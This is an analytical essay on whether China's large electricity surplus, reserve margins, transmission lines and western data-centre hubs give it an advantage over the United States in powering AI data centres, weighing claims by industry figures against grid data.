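# Does China's power buildout remove the energy bottleneck for AI data centres?

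## The claim and the people who make it

AI models run in data centres, large buildings that hold thousands of specialised chips and the equipment to power and cool them. The largest planned ones would each draw as much electricity as a city. In the United States, companies that build data centres have struggled to get enough power on time. China generates far more electricity than the United States and adds power plants much faster. Since 2025, some executives, investors and analysts have argued that this gives China an advantage in AI.

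The strong form of the argument is that electricity will decide the AI race and that China has the electricity. The weak form is only that a lack of electricity isn't holding Chinese AI back. Someone can accept the weak form and still expect China to stay behind, if something other than power is scarce there. Much of the public argument switches between the two forms, sometimes within a single interview.

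### Capacity, generation and location

Installed capacity, measured in gigawatts (GW), is the most power a country's plants could produce at one moment under ideal conditions. One GW is roughly enough for a small American city. Generation, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), is the electricity the plants produce over a period. A plant that ran at one GW all year would generate 8.76 TWh.

Power plants produce well below their installed capacity on average, because the sun sets, the wind drops and operators hold some plants back until demand rises. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) puts American installed capacity at 1,251 GW. Average American output is only about 500 GW. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) puts China's 2025 generation at 10,600 TWh, which is 2.4 times the American total and equals an average output of about 1,200 GW.

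The gap between capacity and generation is widest for solar power. At Davos in January 2026, in a conversation that the World Economic Forum published, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, estimated the steady power that solar can supply with batteries by dividing its capacity by four or five. He started from 1,000 GW of new Chinese solar a year and got about 250 GW. The division is reasonable, but the starting figure looks far too high, since OpenAI counted 429 GW of new Chinese capacity of every kind in 2024.

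Generation figures are national totals for a year, but a data centre needs power at one site, at every hour it runs. In late 2025 Microsoft had AI chips that it could not plug in for lack of power, according to Tom's Hardware's *'China is going to win the AI race'*. The US was producing some 500 GW at the time, but Microsoft lacked finished buildings with live power connections, which national generation totals don't count.

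### The "solved problem"

The claim reached a wide audience in August 2025, when Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, returned from a tour of Chinese AI hubs and wrote on X that people there considered energy a "solved problem". Ma told Roytburg (2025), in *AI experts return from China stunned*, that she was not an energy expert and was relying on her meetings and conversations with insiders. Her account is decent evidence that the people building Chinese AI were not worried about power, but it is not a good guide to how much spare power there was.

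David Fishman, an analyst of China's electricity sector, gave the reasoning in the same article. He said China has spent decades building plants and lines ahead of demand, so its reserve margin (capacity above peak demand) is 80–100%, compared with about 15% in American regional grids. By his account, Chinese planners see data centres as a convenient way to "soak up oversupply". If AI demand grew faster than new wind and solar, idle coal plants could cover the difference, which he called undesirable "but doable".

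Both made the weak claim. Fishman did say the United States could not compete on energy infrastructure, but the suggestion that "the race may already be over" came from Fortune's headline.

Later that year, Ma narrowed the claim in *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, writing that China had solved the problem "at least for the near term". Ma cited an estimate by the bank Macquarie that, through 2030, China's AI sector would need power equal to 1–5% of what the country had added in the previous five years, compared with 50–70% in the US. The low forecast for Chinese demand may partly reflect a shortage of chips.

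Alongside it, Ma published a translated article by Weijin Research, which argued that China's difficulty comes at a later step, when electricity is turned into computing. Weijin Research compared a Huawei system with an Nvidia one and found that Huawei's used more than twice as much electricity per calculation, enough to cancel out China's lower electricity price. Ma agreed in her own summary that China's immediate challenge was how efficiently it turned power into usable computing.

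### OpenAI's "electron gap"

OpenAI turned the comparison into a policy request. On 27 October 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane (2025), wrote to the White House science office that China had added 429 GW of capacity in 2024 and the United States 51 GW. OpenAI had called this difference the "electron gap" a month earlier. Lehane asked for a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year, about double the American rate, and warned that the country could not keep its AI lead if the gap persisted. OpenAI's public version of the request, *Seizing the AI opportunity*, used the slogan "Electrons are the new oil".

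The letter warns about how America might lose its lead, but does not predict that China will take it. Lehane's details also suggest that the headline capacity figures are a poor guide to the problem. The OpenAI sites announced by then had nearly 7 GW of planned capacity over three years, far less than the 51 GW the US added in 2024 alone. Other companies also want power, and much new capacity does not run around the clock. Still, a good part of the letter is about delays in connecting power, including a Midwestern transmission line that took 13 years, queues to join the grid, and waits of more than two years for critical equipment. Building 100 GW of power plants a year would not by itself shorten any of these delays.

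### Jensen Huang's several versions

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, has made nearly every version of the claim. On 5 November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China was "going to win the AI race". Within hours he issued a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America" (Axios, *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*, 2025). A week earlier, he had told a conference in Washington that the United States was "well ahead today".

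Energy was one of several reasons Huang gave the newspaper. He also complained of Western cynicism, export controls and the prospect of "50 new regulations" from American states. He said that in China "Power is free", referring to subsidies that had cut some data centres' energy bills by up to half. Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO Says China Will Win the Global AI Race* adds that only centres using Chinese chips could get the subsidies.

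Huang gave a fuller account at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Paoli (2025), in *Nvidia CEO says data centers take about 3 years to construct*, placed the talk in late November, but the host's own transcript, CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), has the date as 3 December. Asked whether America was really losing, Huang said the headline had left out the disclaimer, and went through AI as a "five-layer cake":

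- Energy: China has "twice the amount of energy" and is growing fast, while the United States is flat.
- Chips: the United States is "generations ahead".
- Infrastructure: China builds much faster.
- Models: the best American ones lead by about six months, but China is well ahead in open-source models.
- Applications: the Chinese public is far more favourable to AI, which should help its spread.

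Nobody wins outright on that scorecard, and Huang himself said the matter was more complicated than one simple answer.

The scorecard does not show how an advantage in energy could make up for a disadvantage in chips. Huang made that argument in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Because AI work can be split across many chips, he argued, a country with weaker chips can use four or ten times as many, provided it can power them all. A country with unlimited power would then have no reason to care about performance per watt. "When you have an abundance of energy, it makes up for chips," he said, adding that China had data centres standing empty and "fully powered".

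Patel doubted that China could manufacture enough chips for this plan, and chip supply is its weak point. Cheap power can make up for inefficient chips but not for a shortage of them, and the worse each chip is, the more of them the plan requires. Patel also said that if China has spare power but too few chips, every chip Nvidia sells there adds to Chinese computing, which is an argument for export controls. Huang answered that if America gave up the Chinese market, it would lose its lead in the chip industry over the long run. In the same conversation he said flatly that the United States was ahead.

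### Forecasts of a Chinese lead

Musk has made the strongest version of the claim. On the Moonshots podcast of 6 January 2026, he predicted that, on current trends, China would "far exceed the rest of the world in AI compute" (quoted in Briefly's *Elon Musk says China will 'far exceed the rest of the world'*). He expected Chinese electricity output to reach about three times the American level in 2026. At Davos that month, he said that chip production was growing exponentially while electricity supply was growing by only a few per cent a year, so the world would soon make more chips than it could switch on, "except for China".

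That reasoning explains why others might stall, but China also needs advanced chips to pull ahead. In July 2026 Musk gave Chinese companies a "good chance" of leading "at some point", according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. He acknowledged their shortage of advanced chips and said he expected China to end it by building its own lithography machines, the tools that print circuits onto silicon. His forecast therefore depends on China's progress in chip-making as well as its electricity supply.

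Investors have also taken up the theme. In March 2026 Christopher Wood, head of equity research at the investment bank Jefferies, said that China had "unlimited access to cheap energy" while America had a "massive energy bottleneck". *China could be the 'big winner' in the AI race* (Gordon, 2026) also quoted Wood's colleague Mohit Kumar, who called China the big winner and gave power as one reason, along with share valuations and wider adoption. Wood expected companies that make large language models to end up like utilities, with poor returns. He expected China to prosper in cheap applications that run on open-source models and cheap power, which it could do without having the best model or the most computing.

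### More power, cheaper power, faster building, victory

These statements combine four assertions, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. China indisputably has more power, and the speakers all agree on that.

Chinese power is cheaper than American power in some places. Huang told CSIS, in an exchange about discounts for chip companies, that American energy probably cost "four to eight times" as much. The Weijin article gives a much smaller gap, with subsidised data centres in China's national computing hubs paying under 5.6 US cents per kilowatt-hour, against an American industrial average of 9.1 cents. Baidu's chief financial officer, Henry He, told the Jefferies conference that power cost as little as five cents in western provinces, 25 cents in Beijing or Shanghai and 40 cents in some parts of the United States. A ratio of eight comes from comparing the cheapest Chinese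 power with the most expensive American power.

Huang supported his claim about construction speed by saying that an American AI data centre takes about three years to build, while China "can build a hospital in a weekend". China does build quickly, but a hospital is a different project, and he didn't say how long a data centre takes to build there. The claim of eventual victory is a forecast, which electricity statistics cannot establish.

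### What the speakers stand to gain

Most of these people benefit if their audience believes them. Huang has described China as a $50 billion opportunity for Nvidia and opposes the export limits that keep the company out. Nolan (2025) noted this possible vested interest at the time in *Is China about to win the AI race*. More American power would also let Huang's customers at home install more chips. In June 2026 he still called the United States "woefully behind in energy production" in an interview with Boak (2026), *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*. OpenAI wants faster permits, new transmission lines and tax credits that would cover AI data centres. Ma organises investor trips to China, and her article on power advertised a five-day energy tour. Musk's companies are expanding in solar power, and he described plans for solar-powered AI satellites on the same podcast, which The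 Singju Post (2026) transcribed. Jefferies had already cut its exposure to American technology shares when Kumar praised China's prospects. People on the other side have stakes too. Dario Amodei, who supports export controls, runs Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories.

A speaker's interest doesn't make a claim false. China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025, so Huang's "twice" was, if anything, low. Interest matters more when listeners have to take the speaker's word. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called Huang an "unreliable narrator" who was promoting his own agenda. Huang's claims that China already has plenty of chips and that energy makes up for weak ones most need outside evidence, because export controls achieve little if both are true. The OpenAI claim that most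 needs it is that regulation is what holds back the American power supply.

### From power plant to computing

For Chinese electricity to become Chinese computing, four things must all be true.

1. Spare power exists. After homes and factories have taken what they need, plants can still supply more, including at the hour of highest demand.
2. The power reaches the site. This takes lines, substations and interconnection, meaning the studies, approvals and works that a large user needs before it can join the grid.
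3. The site suits the work. China has steered many data centres towards its energy-rich interior under a programme called East Data, West Computing, and a site there has to be useful to customers who are mostly elsewhere.
4. There are chips to run.

A surplus at one link does not repair a shortage at another. At any one site, the number of chips that can run is the smaller of two quantities:

chips running = min (chips on hand, power delivered ÷ power per chip)

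Suppose a site receives 100 megawatts and each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, needs two kilowatts, so the site can run 50,000 chips. If its owner has only 20,000, doubling the power supply adds no computing capacity. If the owner has 80,000, then 30,000 sit idle for lack of power, a problem Microsoft has also had.

The weak form of the claim requires only that power is not the limiting factor in China, and a shortage of chips makes that condition easier to meet. The strong form requires all four links to hold on a larger scale than in the United States, and it requires the American power shortage to last.

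## What the Chinese and US grids can deliver to a data centre

China generated 10,600 TWh in 2025, and data centres used about 2% of it. Homes, factories and vehicles used nearly all the rest, so new data centres depend on spare capacity.

### Growth in supply and in data-centre demand

China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and a commonly cited 543 GW in 2025. Official statistics support the 2025 figure. Mysteel's *China's installed solar power capacity up 35.4% to 1.20 billion kilowatts* (2026) reports that China's National Energy Administration put year-end capacity at 3,890 GW, up 16.1%, which implies an increase of about 540 GW. The China Electricity Council, the industry's association, counts 550 GW, according to Zhitongcaijing's *Electricity consumption is expected to increase by 5%-6% year-on-year in 2026* (2026). The council's total may be higher because it doesn't subtract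 plant closures. The United States added 53 GW of large-scale generation and storage in 2025, according to Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*.

China's capacity additions have since slowed. Companies added 160 GW in the first half of 2026, and the CEC expects about 400 GW for the full year, according to Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026). Yew and Wen reported that China plans to add 1,500 GW in 2026–2030. That averages 300 GW a year, far below the 2025 pace but more than five times what the US added in 2025.

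Chinese data centres used 196 TWh in 2025, or 1.9% of national consumption, up from 82 TWh in 2019, according to Zhao, Fan and Han's *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* (2026). Some sources give a share of 1.68%, which is probably the figure for 2024. National consumption that year was 9,850 TWh, according to the official figure in Xinhua's *China's power use up 6.8 pct in 2024* (2025), and 1.68% of that is 165 TWh. This falls between the 196 TWh for 2025 and the 150 TWh that CAICT, a government research institute, gives for 2023 in *中国绿色算力发展研究报告* (2024).

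Some estimates are lower, presumably because they count fewer facilities. Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* gives a share of 1.2% for 2025. Electricity use in the official category of "internet data services" was only 69.5 TWh in the first eight months of 2026, though it grew by 42.5%, according to Xinhua's *China's August power use tops 1 trillion kWh again* (2026).

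Data centres take about 6% of US electricity demand, and Goldman Sachs expects 11% by 2030 (Cingari, 2025, *America Could Lose AI Race Against China Due To Power Crunch*). Six per cent of US generation is around 265 TWh, only about a third more than Chinese data centres use, but the US grid is less than half the size of China's.

### The reserve margin, recalculated

David Fishman told Roytburg that China's reserve margin had never dipped below 80–100%. The formula is simple:

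reserve margin = (capacity − peak demand) ÷ peak demand

Chinese demand reached a record 1,557 GW in the summer of 2026, according to Mysteel's *China's summer power load hits record, coal still reigns despite falling share* (2026). Using every plant that stood at the end of 2025, by the count in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026), the margin is:

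(3,891 − 1,557) ÷ 1,557 = 150%

So Fishman's range is, if anything, low. But nearly half of the 3,891 GW of capacity is wind and solar, which produced only 22% of China's electricity in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). Wind and solar may produce almost nothing on a still evening.

Grid planners count only firm capacity, the part they can rely on when supply is tightest. As a country builds more solar, each additional farm adds less firm capacity, because solar farms all generate at roughly the same hours. In an extreme case, planners in parts of Texas count additional solar as adding essentially no firm capacity, according to *US Grid Constraints*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026).

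If wind and solar are counted at 10% of their installed capacity and every other plant in full, firm capacity is 2,234 GW and the margin drops from 150% to 43%. The table also allows for breakdowns at other plants and for low rivers. Its 92% for thermal and nuclear plants is close to the availability rates that the CEC publishes, while the 70% for hydropower and the 10% for wind and solar are assumptions.

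| Type of plant | Installed, end of 2025 (GW) | Share counted as firm | Firm capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal, mostly coal | 1,539 | 92% | 1,416 |
| Hydropower | 448 | 70% | 314 |
| Nuclear | 62 | 92% | 57 |
| Wind | 640 | 10% | 64 |
| Solar | 1,202 | 10% | 120 |
| Total | 3,891 | | 1,971 |

(1,971 − 1,557) ÷ 1,557 = 27%

China's margin is 15% if wind and solar receive no credit and 38% if they receive 20%. The 27% estimate is slightly low because it omits batteries and the plants that opened in early 2026, but it is still far below 150%. Goldman puts the equivalent US margin at 19%, down from 26% five years earlier. On this basis, China has a larger margin than the US, but its advantage is much smaller than the five- or sixfold one that Fishman's comparison suggests.

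Winter demand is a useful check because solar contributes little on a January evening. Demand peaked at 1,417 GW in January 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The country's electricity load reached a new high* (2026). At 92% availability, China's thermal and nuclear plants could have met that demand with about 56 GW to spare, before counting any hydropower or wind.

China's spare power capacity grows by less than the capacity it builds. The CEC expected China to add at least 400 GW in 2026, but only about 100 GW of that was effective capacity, roughly equal to the expected rise in peak demand, according to Liao (2026), in *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*. On that forecast, spare capacity would have stayed about the same. Peak demand actually rose by only 50 GW, so spare capacity probably grew somewhat.

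### How Goldman reached 400 GW

Goldman's widely quoted forecast is that China will have about 400 GW of spare capacity in 2030, with effective capacity 25% above summer peak demand. These figures imply a peak of around 1,600 GW and effective capacity of around 2,000 GW. China's peak demand came within 45 GW of 1,600 GW in 2026, and the table above shows that it already has nearly 2,000 GW of firm capacity. Peak demand and firm capacity will probably both be higher by 2030. Whether the gap between them is still 400 GW depends much more on how many coal, nuclear and hydropower plants and batteries China builds than on its total solar capacity.

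Not all of a grid's spare capacity can go to new customers, either. Goldman Sachs considers supply critically tight when the reserve falls to 15%. If China kept that much in reserve, only 160 GW of the 400 GW would be available. That would still be plenty for China's own data centres. Goldman puts their current capacity at around 30 GW, and Rystad expects it to reach a little over 60 GW by 2030.

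Goldman's better-known comparison is less reliable. It puts China's future spare power at more than three times what all the world's data centres will need, assuming world demand of about 120 GW in 2030. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States alone to add 84 GW of data centres that year.

### Rationing and rival demand

China rationed electricity in 2021, when coal ran short, and again in 2022, when drought cut hydropower in Sichuan. According to Fishman, the national reserve margin was at least 80% throughout. But some plants lacked fuel or water, and power from elsewhere in the country could not reach the places that were short. A high national margin therefore does not guarantee supply to any one customer.

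The shortages set off China's power buildout of recent years, according to *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US* (Murtaugh, 2025). Before the summer of 2026, power plants held more than 200 million tonnes of coal, enough for over 30 days, and officials prepared contingency plans for the provinces with the tightest supply, according to *发改委部署全国迎峰度夏能源保供工作* (Han, 2026). Electricity demand broke its record four times that summer, and the state planning agency said the grid had coped.

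China's grid coped with summer demand partly by asking customers to use less. According to Kang (2026), *高温大考下的城市“隐形电厂”*, on 14 July grid operators raised the settings on office air conditioners by one degree and data centres moved non-urgent computing to other hours. In energy-rich eastern Inner Mongolia, demand broke the local record five times in July, and the grid company kept rationing in its plans as a last resort, People's Daily (2026) reported. A repeat of the 2021 power shortages looks much less likely than it did, though local shortages during a heatwave remain possible.

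Data centres also have to share the growth in supply with other users. The research firm Bernstein expects Chinese consumption to reach 13,500 TWh by 2030, with data centres taking 3%, according to Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*. Consumption would then be about 3,100 TWh higher than in 2025, and data centres would account for only about 210 TWh of the increase. Much of the rest comes from electric vehicles and from factories switching from fossil fuels to electricity. Vehicle charging and battery swapping used 41 TWh more in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier, about twice the increase for internet data services.

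Bernstein is right that China isn't building all these plants for AI, but data centres should need only a small share of the country's power. CAICT expects them to use 500 TWh in 2030, or 700 TWh if AI grows explosively, according to Zhao and colleagues. Even the higher figure would be only 5.3% of national demand, less than the American share today. China's total demand grew 4.3% in the first eight months of 2026, slower than the little over 5% a year that Bernstein's forecast requires.

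### Moving power across China

Much of China's coal, wind and sunshine is in the north and west, and most of its big cities are near the coast. To connect them, China has built ultra-high-voltage (UHV) lines, which run at about 800 kilovolts or more for direct current. Two formulas explain the high voltage:

power = voltage × current

heat loss = current² × resistance

Doubling a line's voltage halves the current needed to carry the same power. The power lost as heat in the line is proportional to the square of the current, so it falls to a quarter.

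The longest of these lines, Changji–Guquan, runs 3,293 km from Xinjiang in the far west to Anhui, near the east coast. According to Golden's *Transmission Dominance with Chinese Characteristics*, it can carry 12 GW at 1,100 kilovolts. Its two conductors are at plus and minus 1,100 kilovolts, a difference of 2,200 kilovolts, so full power takes about 5,500 amps. Halving the voltage would double the current to about 11,000 amps and quadruple the power lost as heat in the same wires, for example from 5% to 20%.

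The Changji–Guquan line would deliver 105 TWh a year at full load, more than half of what Chinese data centres used in 2025. But China's direct-current lines ran at about 52% of their capacity that year, according to the CEC. China had completed 24 UHV direct-current projects by early 2026, with 340 GW of west-to-east capacity, according to Chinascope. It aims for more than 420 GW by 2030.

Even with these lines, only about a fifth of the power China consumes crosses a provincial border. Golden, an economist at Argonne National Laboratory in the US, writes that provincial governments often favour local generators and resist trade with their neighbours. When shortages came, officials tended to build more plants in their own provinces instead of importing more power. This makes sense for them, because a local plant brings jobs and tax revenue and gives them control of its output in a crisis.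 A national surplus therefore contains many separate provincial reserves. Trade between provinces grew by 6.3% in 2025, while consumption grew by 5.0%, so the barriers are slowly coming down.

Shanghai has the most to lose if electricity imports fail. Its demand peaked at 42.2 GW in 2025, while its own plants never produced more than 23.7 GW, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告* (2026). The city bought nearly half of its electricity from elsewhere. Data centres are also multiplying there. Wood Mackenzie's *Powering China's data centres* forecasts that those in Shanghai, Hebei and Zhejiang will together use 148 TWh by 2030.

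Some power in western China goes to waste. Reuters reported that curtailment of solar power rose from 3.9% to 6.6% in the first half of 2025, and reached 34% in Tibet. Curtailed solar power is cheap but available only during the day, so a data centre that runs all night also needs batteries or, more often, coal.

The local grid connection can be the slowest part of getting power to a data centre. Zhao and colleagues found that a large Chinese data centre takes 8 to 24 months to build, while a new substation takes three to five years to plan, approve and build. In the northern city of Datong, computing already accounts for 26% of the local grid's load. In Gui'an, in the south-west, the power authorities had to build a 500-kilovolt substation to double the area's grid capacity. Chinese developers can therefore face the same kind of delay as American ones, though in fewer places.

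### Delays on the American grid

American companies built 55 miles of high-voltage transmission line in 2023, down from an average of about 1,700 miles a year in the early 2010s, according to Golden. No single agency can order a line across several states, and any one of those states can refuse a permit. Of the power plant projects that asked for a grid connection between 2000 and 2019, only 13% were running by the end of 2024.

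Equipment is also in short supply. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that gas turbines and large transformers take three to four years to arrive, up from a historical norm of about 18 months. They expect American companies to add only about 15 GW of firm capacity a year in the near term, for all customers. They also expect the grid as a whole to run out of capacity for new large users by 2027.

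PJM, the regional market that covers Virginia and its huge cluster of data centres, is already short of capacity. Its capacity auction for 2027–2028 produced a reserve margin of 14.4% against a target of 20%, a gap of about 6.5 GW. According to Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026), Goldman found eight of the 13 American regional grids at or below its critical level for spare capacity in 2025, and expected almost all of them to lack critical spare capacity by 2030.

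The problem for developers is often that power arrives later than promised. A utility might promise 500 megawatts for 2027, then postpone delivery until 2029 because a transformer or breaker is late. The utility usually pays no penalty, while the developer may have billions of dollars tied up in chips and buildings.

### Gas plants at the data centre

Data-centre companies have responded by building their own power plants, mostly gas-fired. This behind-the-meter power avoids some or all of the wait for the grid. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, another SemiAnalysis study, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) counted 75 GW of firm equipment orders for American and other AI sites by September 2026, about 20 GW from the second quarter alone. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will run on more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each. Together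 they can supply over 2.1 GW for 1.4 GW of computing equipment, leaving spare capacity for cooling and breakdowns.

Much more behind-the-meter power has been ordered than is running. The same study estimates that only about 3 GW of American computing equipment will run on it by the end of 2026. An air permit for on-site generation can take a year or more even in the fastest states. Lenders want a committed customer before they pay for equipment, but customers want a credible schedule before they commit. After permit delays, Oracle's Project Jupiter switched to fuel cells, which pollute less, but then its pipeline also ran late. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of this market and was an early enthusiast for it, so its account of the obstacles is perhaps more persuasive than its optimism about growth.

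Other researchers also think the American problem looks worse than it is. Anson Ho and three colleagues argued in December 2025 that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think", in an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch's data give that view some support, since the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But at the American sites of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, Epoch counted only 0.3 GW in operation by April 2026, out of more than 9 GW that it projects by 2029. The rest still has to arrive on time, though some of it was always due later, so the gap doesn't measure delay.

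Holbrook and colleagues estimate the extra cost at about $5 billion for a power plant that supplies one gigawatt of computing equipment. They say a gigawatt can bring in $100 billion a year from paying users, at margins above 90%, which would pay for the plant in about 20 days. That revenue figure is very high and won't apply to every site, but at a tenth of it, with the same margin, the plant would still pay for itself in less than seven months. Morgan Stanley has estimated that American data centres will be 44 GW short of power between 2025 and 2028, according to Reuters. Covering the whole shortfall with on-site plants would cost roughly $220 billion.

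Companies can recover only some of the time lost to grid delays by building their own power plants. Most of those that order on-site power ask for it to start in 2027 or 2028, while grid connections are often delayed until close to 2030. An on-site plant can therefore save a year or more, if the permits are granted and the pipeline is built on schedule. Developers that can't raise the money for a plant have to wait for the utility.

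## Where China puts its data centres, and how well they are used

Since 2022, China has tried to move data centres closer to power supplies in the west through its East Data, West Computing programme, whereas American developers are building power plants beside their data centres. Long-distance lines can carry western electricity to the coast, but data is easier to move, and putting data centres in the west leaves room on those lines for other customers.

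In 2022, about 80% of China's computing was in the east and 70% of its renewable energy was in the west, according to *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, a July 2026 article by Irene and Nick in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Through its Eastern Data, Western Compute plan, the government wanted to move computing closer to that energy and bring investment to poorer provinces. Groenewegen-Lau wrote in *Oceans of data lift all boats* (2022) that the plan "defies market logic", because companies prefer to process data close to their customers.

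The programme has eight hubs, which contain ten clusters of data centres. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* describes where they are:

| Hub | Clusters | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Just north-west of Beijing |
| Yangtze River Delta | Qingpu, Wuhu | Shanghai and neighbouring Anhui |
| Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macau | Shaoguan | North of Guangzhou |
| Chengdu–Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | In or beside two of the largest inland cities |
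| Guizhou | Gui'an | Remote, south-west |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Remote, north-west |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Remote, north-west |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Remote, north |

Only the last four are remote, as Irene and Nick point out, and some remote sites are closer to major cities than others. Ulanqab, an Inner Mongolian city that has become China's largest base for AI computing, is 350 km from Beijing.

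### What cheap power is worth

Data centres in Ulanqab pay 0.30–0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, or about five US cents (Caixin Global, *How a windswept city in north China became an AI powerhouse*, 2026). In Xinjiang, green power costs about a third as much as industrial electricity on the coast (China Daily, *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub*, 2026). The gap is somewhat smaller when solar power is compared with solar power. Small projects sell it for as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west and up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east (The Strategist, *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*).

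Caixin Global reports that Ulanqab's electricity prices can save a one-gigawatt data centre 5 billion yuan ($740 million) a year. Such a centre uses 8.8 TWh a year, so the saving is 0.57 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The comparison must therefore be with a place where power costs around 0.90 yuan per kilowatt-hour.

Even that saving is small beside the cost of the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts the capital cost of one Ulanqab site at $8.4 billion for 221 MW of IT power (the power its computing equipment can draw), or about $38 billion per gigawatt. Three years of cheap power would save $2.2 billion per gigawatt, or 6% of that cost.

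China's planning agency justified the programme by saying that electricity can make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs. Irene and Nick object that operating costs leave out chips and buildings. They cite an estimate by their colleague Aqib Zakaria that electricity is only about 5% of the three-year cost of a 400 MW centre. Both figures can be right, but the second is more useful to a company deciding where to build.

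The stronger reason to build in the west is the large blocks of power available there. Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud told Caixin that small groups of chips used to stay near the coast, while groups of tens or hundreds of thousands have moved inland. Wang also said the main shortage in the supply chain had shifted from processors to storage and then to power. Alibaba Cloud runs nearly half of Ulanqab's data centres, so Wang has an interest in praising the city, though the company has also invested its own money there.

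A cool climate helps too, because cooling is the largest use of electricity in a data centre after the computing itself. Engineers measure the overhead with a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total electricity used ÷ electricity used by the computing equipment

China required data centres to get their power usage effectiveness (PUE) below 1.5 by 2025. PUE is a site's total electricity use divided by the amount its computing equipment uses, so a PUE below 1.5 means that more than two-thirds of the electricity reaches the equipment. The largest sites averaged 1.34 at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). With the same power supply, a site at 1.34 can run 12% more equipment than a site at 1.5. The government also wants new data centres in the hubs to use at least 80% green power, which is easier to arrange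 near wind farms than in central Shanghai.

### Which work can travel

Data centres in Ulanqab are close enough to Beijing for almost any use. Light travels about 200 km through glass fibre in a millisecond, so a signal from Beijing to Ulanqab and back needs at least 3.5 milliseconds. Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026) gives the actual delay as under five milliseconds.

China Daily reports that a signal between Hami, in eastern Xinjiang, and Chongqing takes about 50 milliseconds, above the 30-millisecond limit for uses such as autonomous driving and telemedicine. A direct fibre between the cities, which are roughly 1,900 km apart, would account for no more than about 20 milliseconds of a round trip. Indirect routes and network equipment probably cause most of the rest, so better connections could bring Hami under the limit.

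The original plan gave the western hubs offline work and tasks that need little connection to users, according to TechNode's *Why does China want to build a national data center system by 2025* (2022). Training a large AI model fits that description, because the chips exchange data mainly with each other and nobody is waiting for an instant reply. Film rendering also tolerates delay, but online games and shopping sites have to stay near their users.

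A good deal of inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, can go west, although distance rules out some kinds. A delay of 50 milliseconds hardly matters to someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer. AI companies in eastern cities already send requests to servers in the north-west, some of them for customers overseas. During the 2026 Chinese New Year holiday, a centre in Qingyang handled a surge of billions of image requests for the photo app Meitu. The Strategist, however, argues that inference belongs in the east because it requires low delays, and Wang also sees it moving there.

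### Have the data centres moved west?

Irene and Nick say that Chinese companies mostly build data centres on the outskirts of rich eastern cities, as companies do elsewhere. They cite a 2025 ranking of provinces from CAICT, a government research institute, in which Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu take the first three places, followed by Guizhou and Inner Mongolia.

In the same month Damien Ma, who directs Carnegie China, a research centre in Singapore, published a map in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026). The largest data centre clusters on the map are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia.

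The two sides are probably not counting the same thing. Irene and Nick present the ranking as a list of where the chips are, but it fits poorly with reported computing capacity. Jiangsu, which ranks third, had 88,290 petaflops (quadrillion calculations per second) at the end of 2025, according to the Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). Guizhou, which ranks fourth, had more than 150,000, nearly three times its 2024 figure, according to China Daily (2026). The ranking must either mix capacity with other measures or predate Guizhou's growth. Ma drew his map from public sources and gives no unit for the size of the clusters. Such maps can also include sites that exist only on paper, as Sinocities' map does.

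Official capacity figures allow a rough check. China had 2.4 million petaflops of AI computing in June 2026, nearly 90% of it in the eight hubs, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The remote hubs report the following:

| Remote hub | Capacity (petaflops) | Target for end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | 363,000 (August 2026) | |
| Ningxia, Zhongwei only | 283,100 (August 2026) | |
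| Guizhou | 150,000 (end of 2025) | 190,000 |
| Gansu, Qingyang only | 110,000 (end of 2025) | 200,000 |

Together they have between 906,000 and 1,036,000 petaflops, or 38–43% of the national total, depending on how far Guizhou and Qingyang have got towards their targets. About half of the national total is in the four hubs near big cities.

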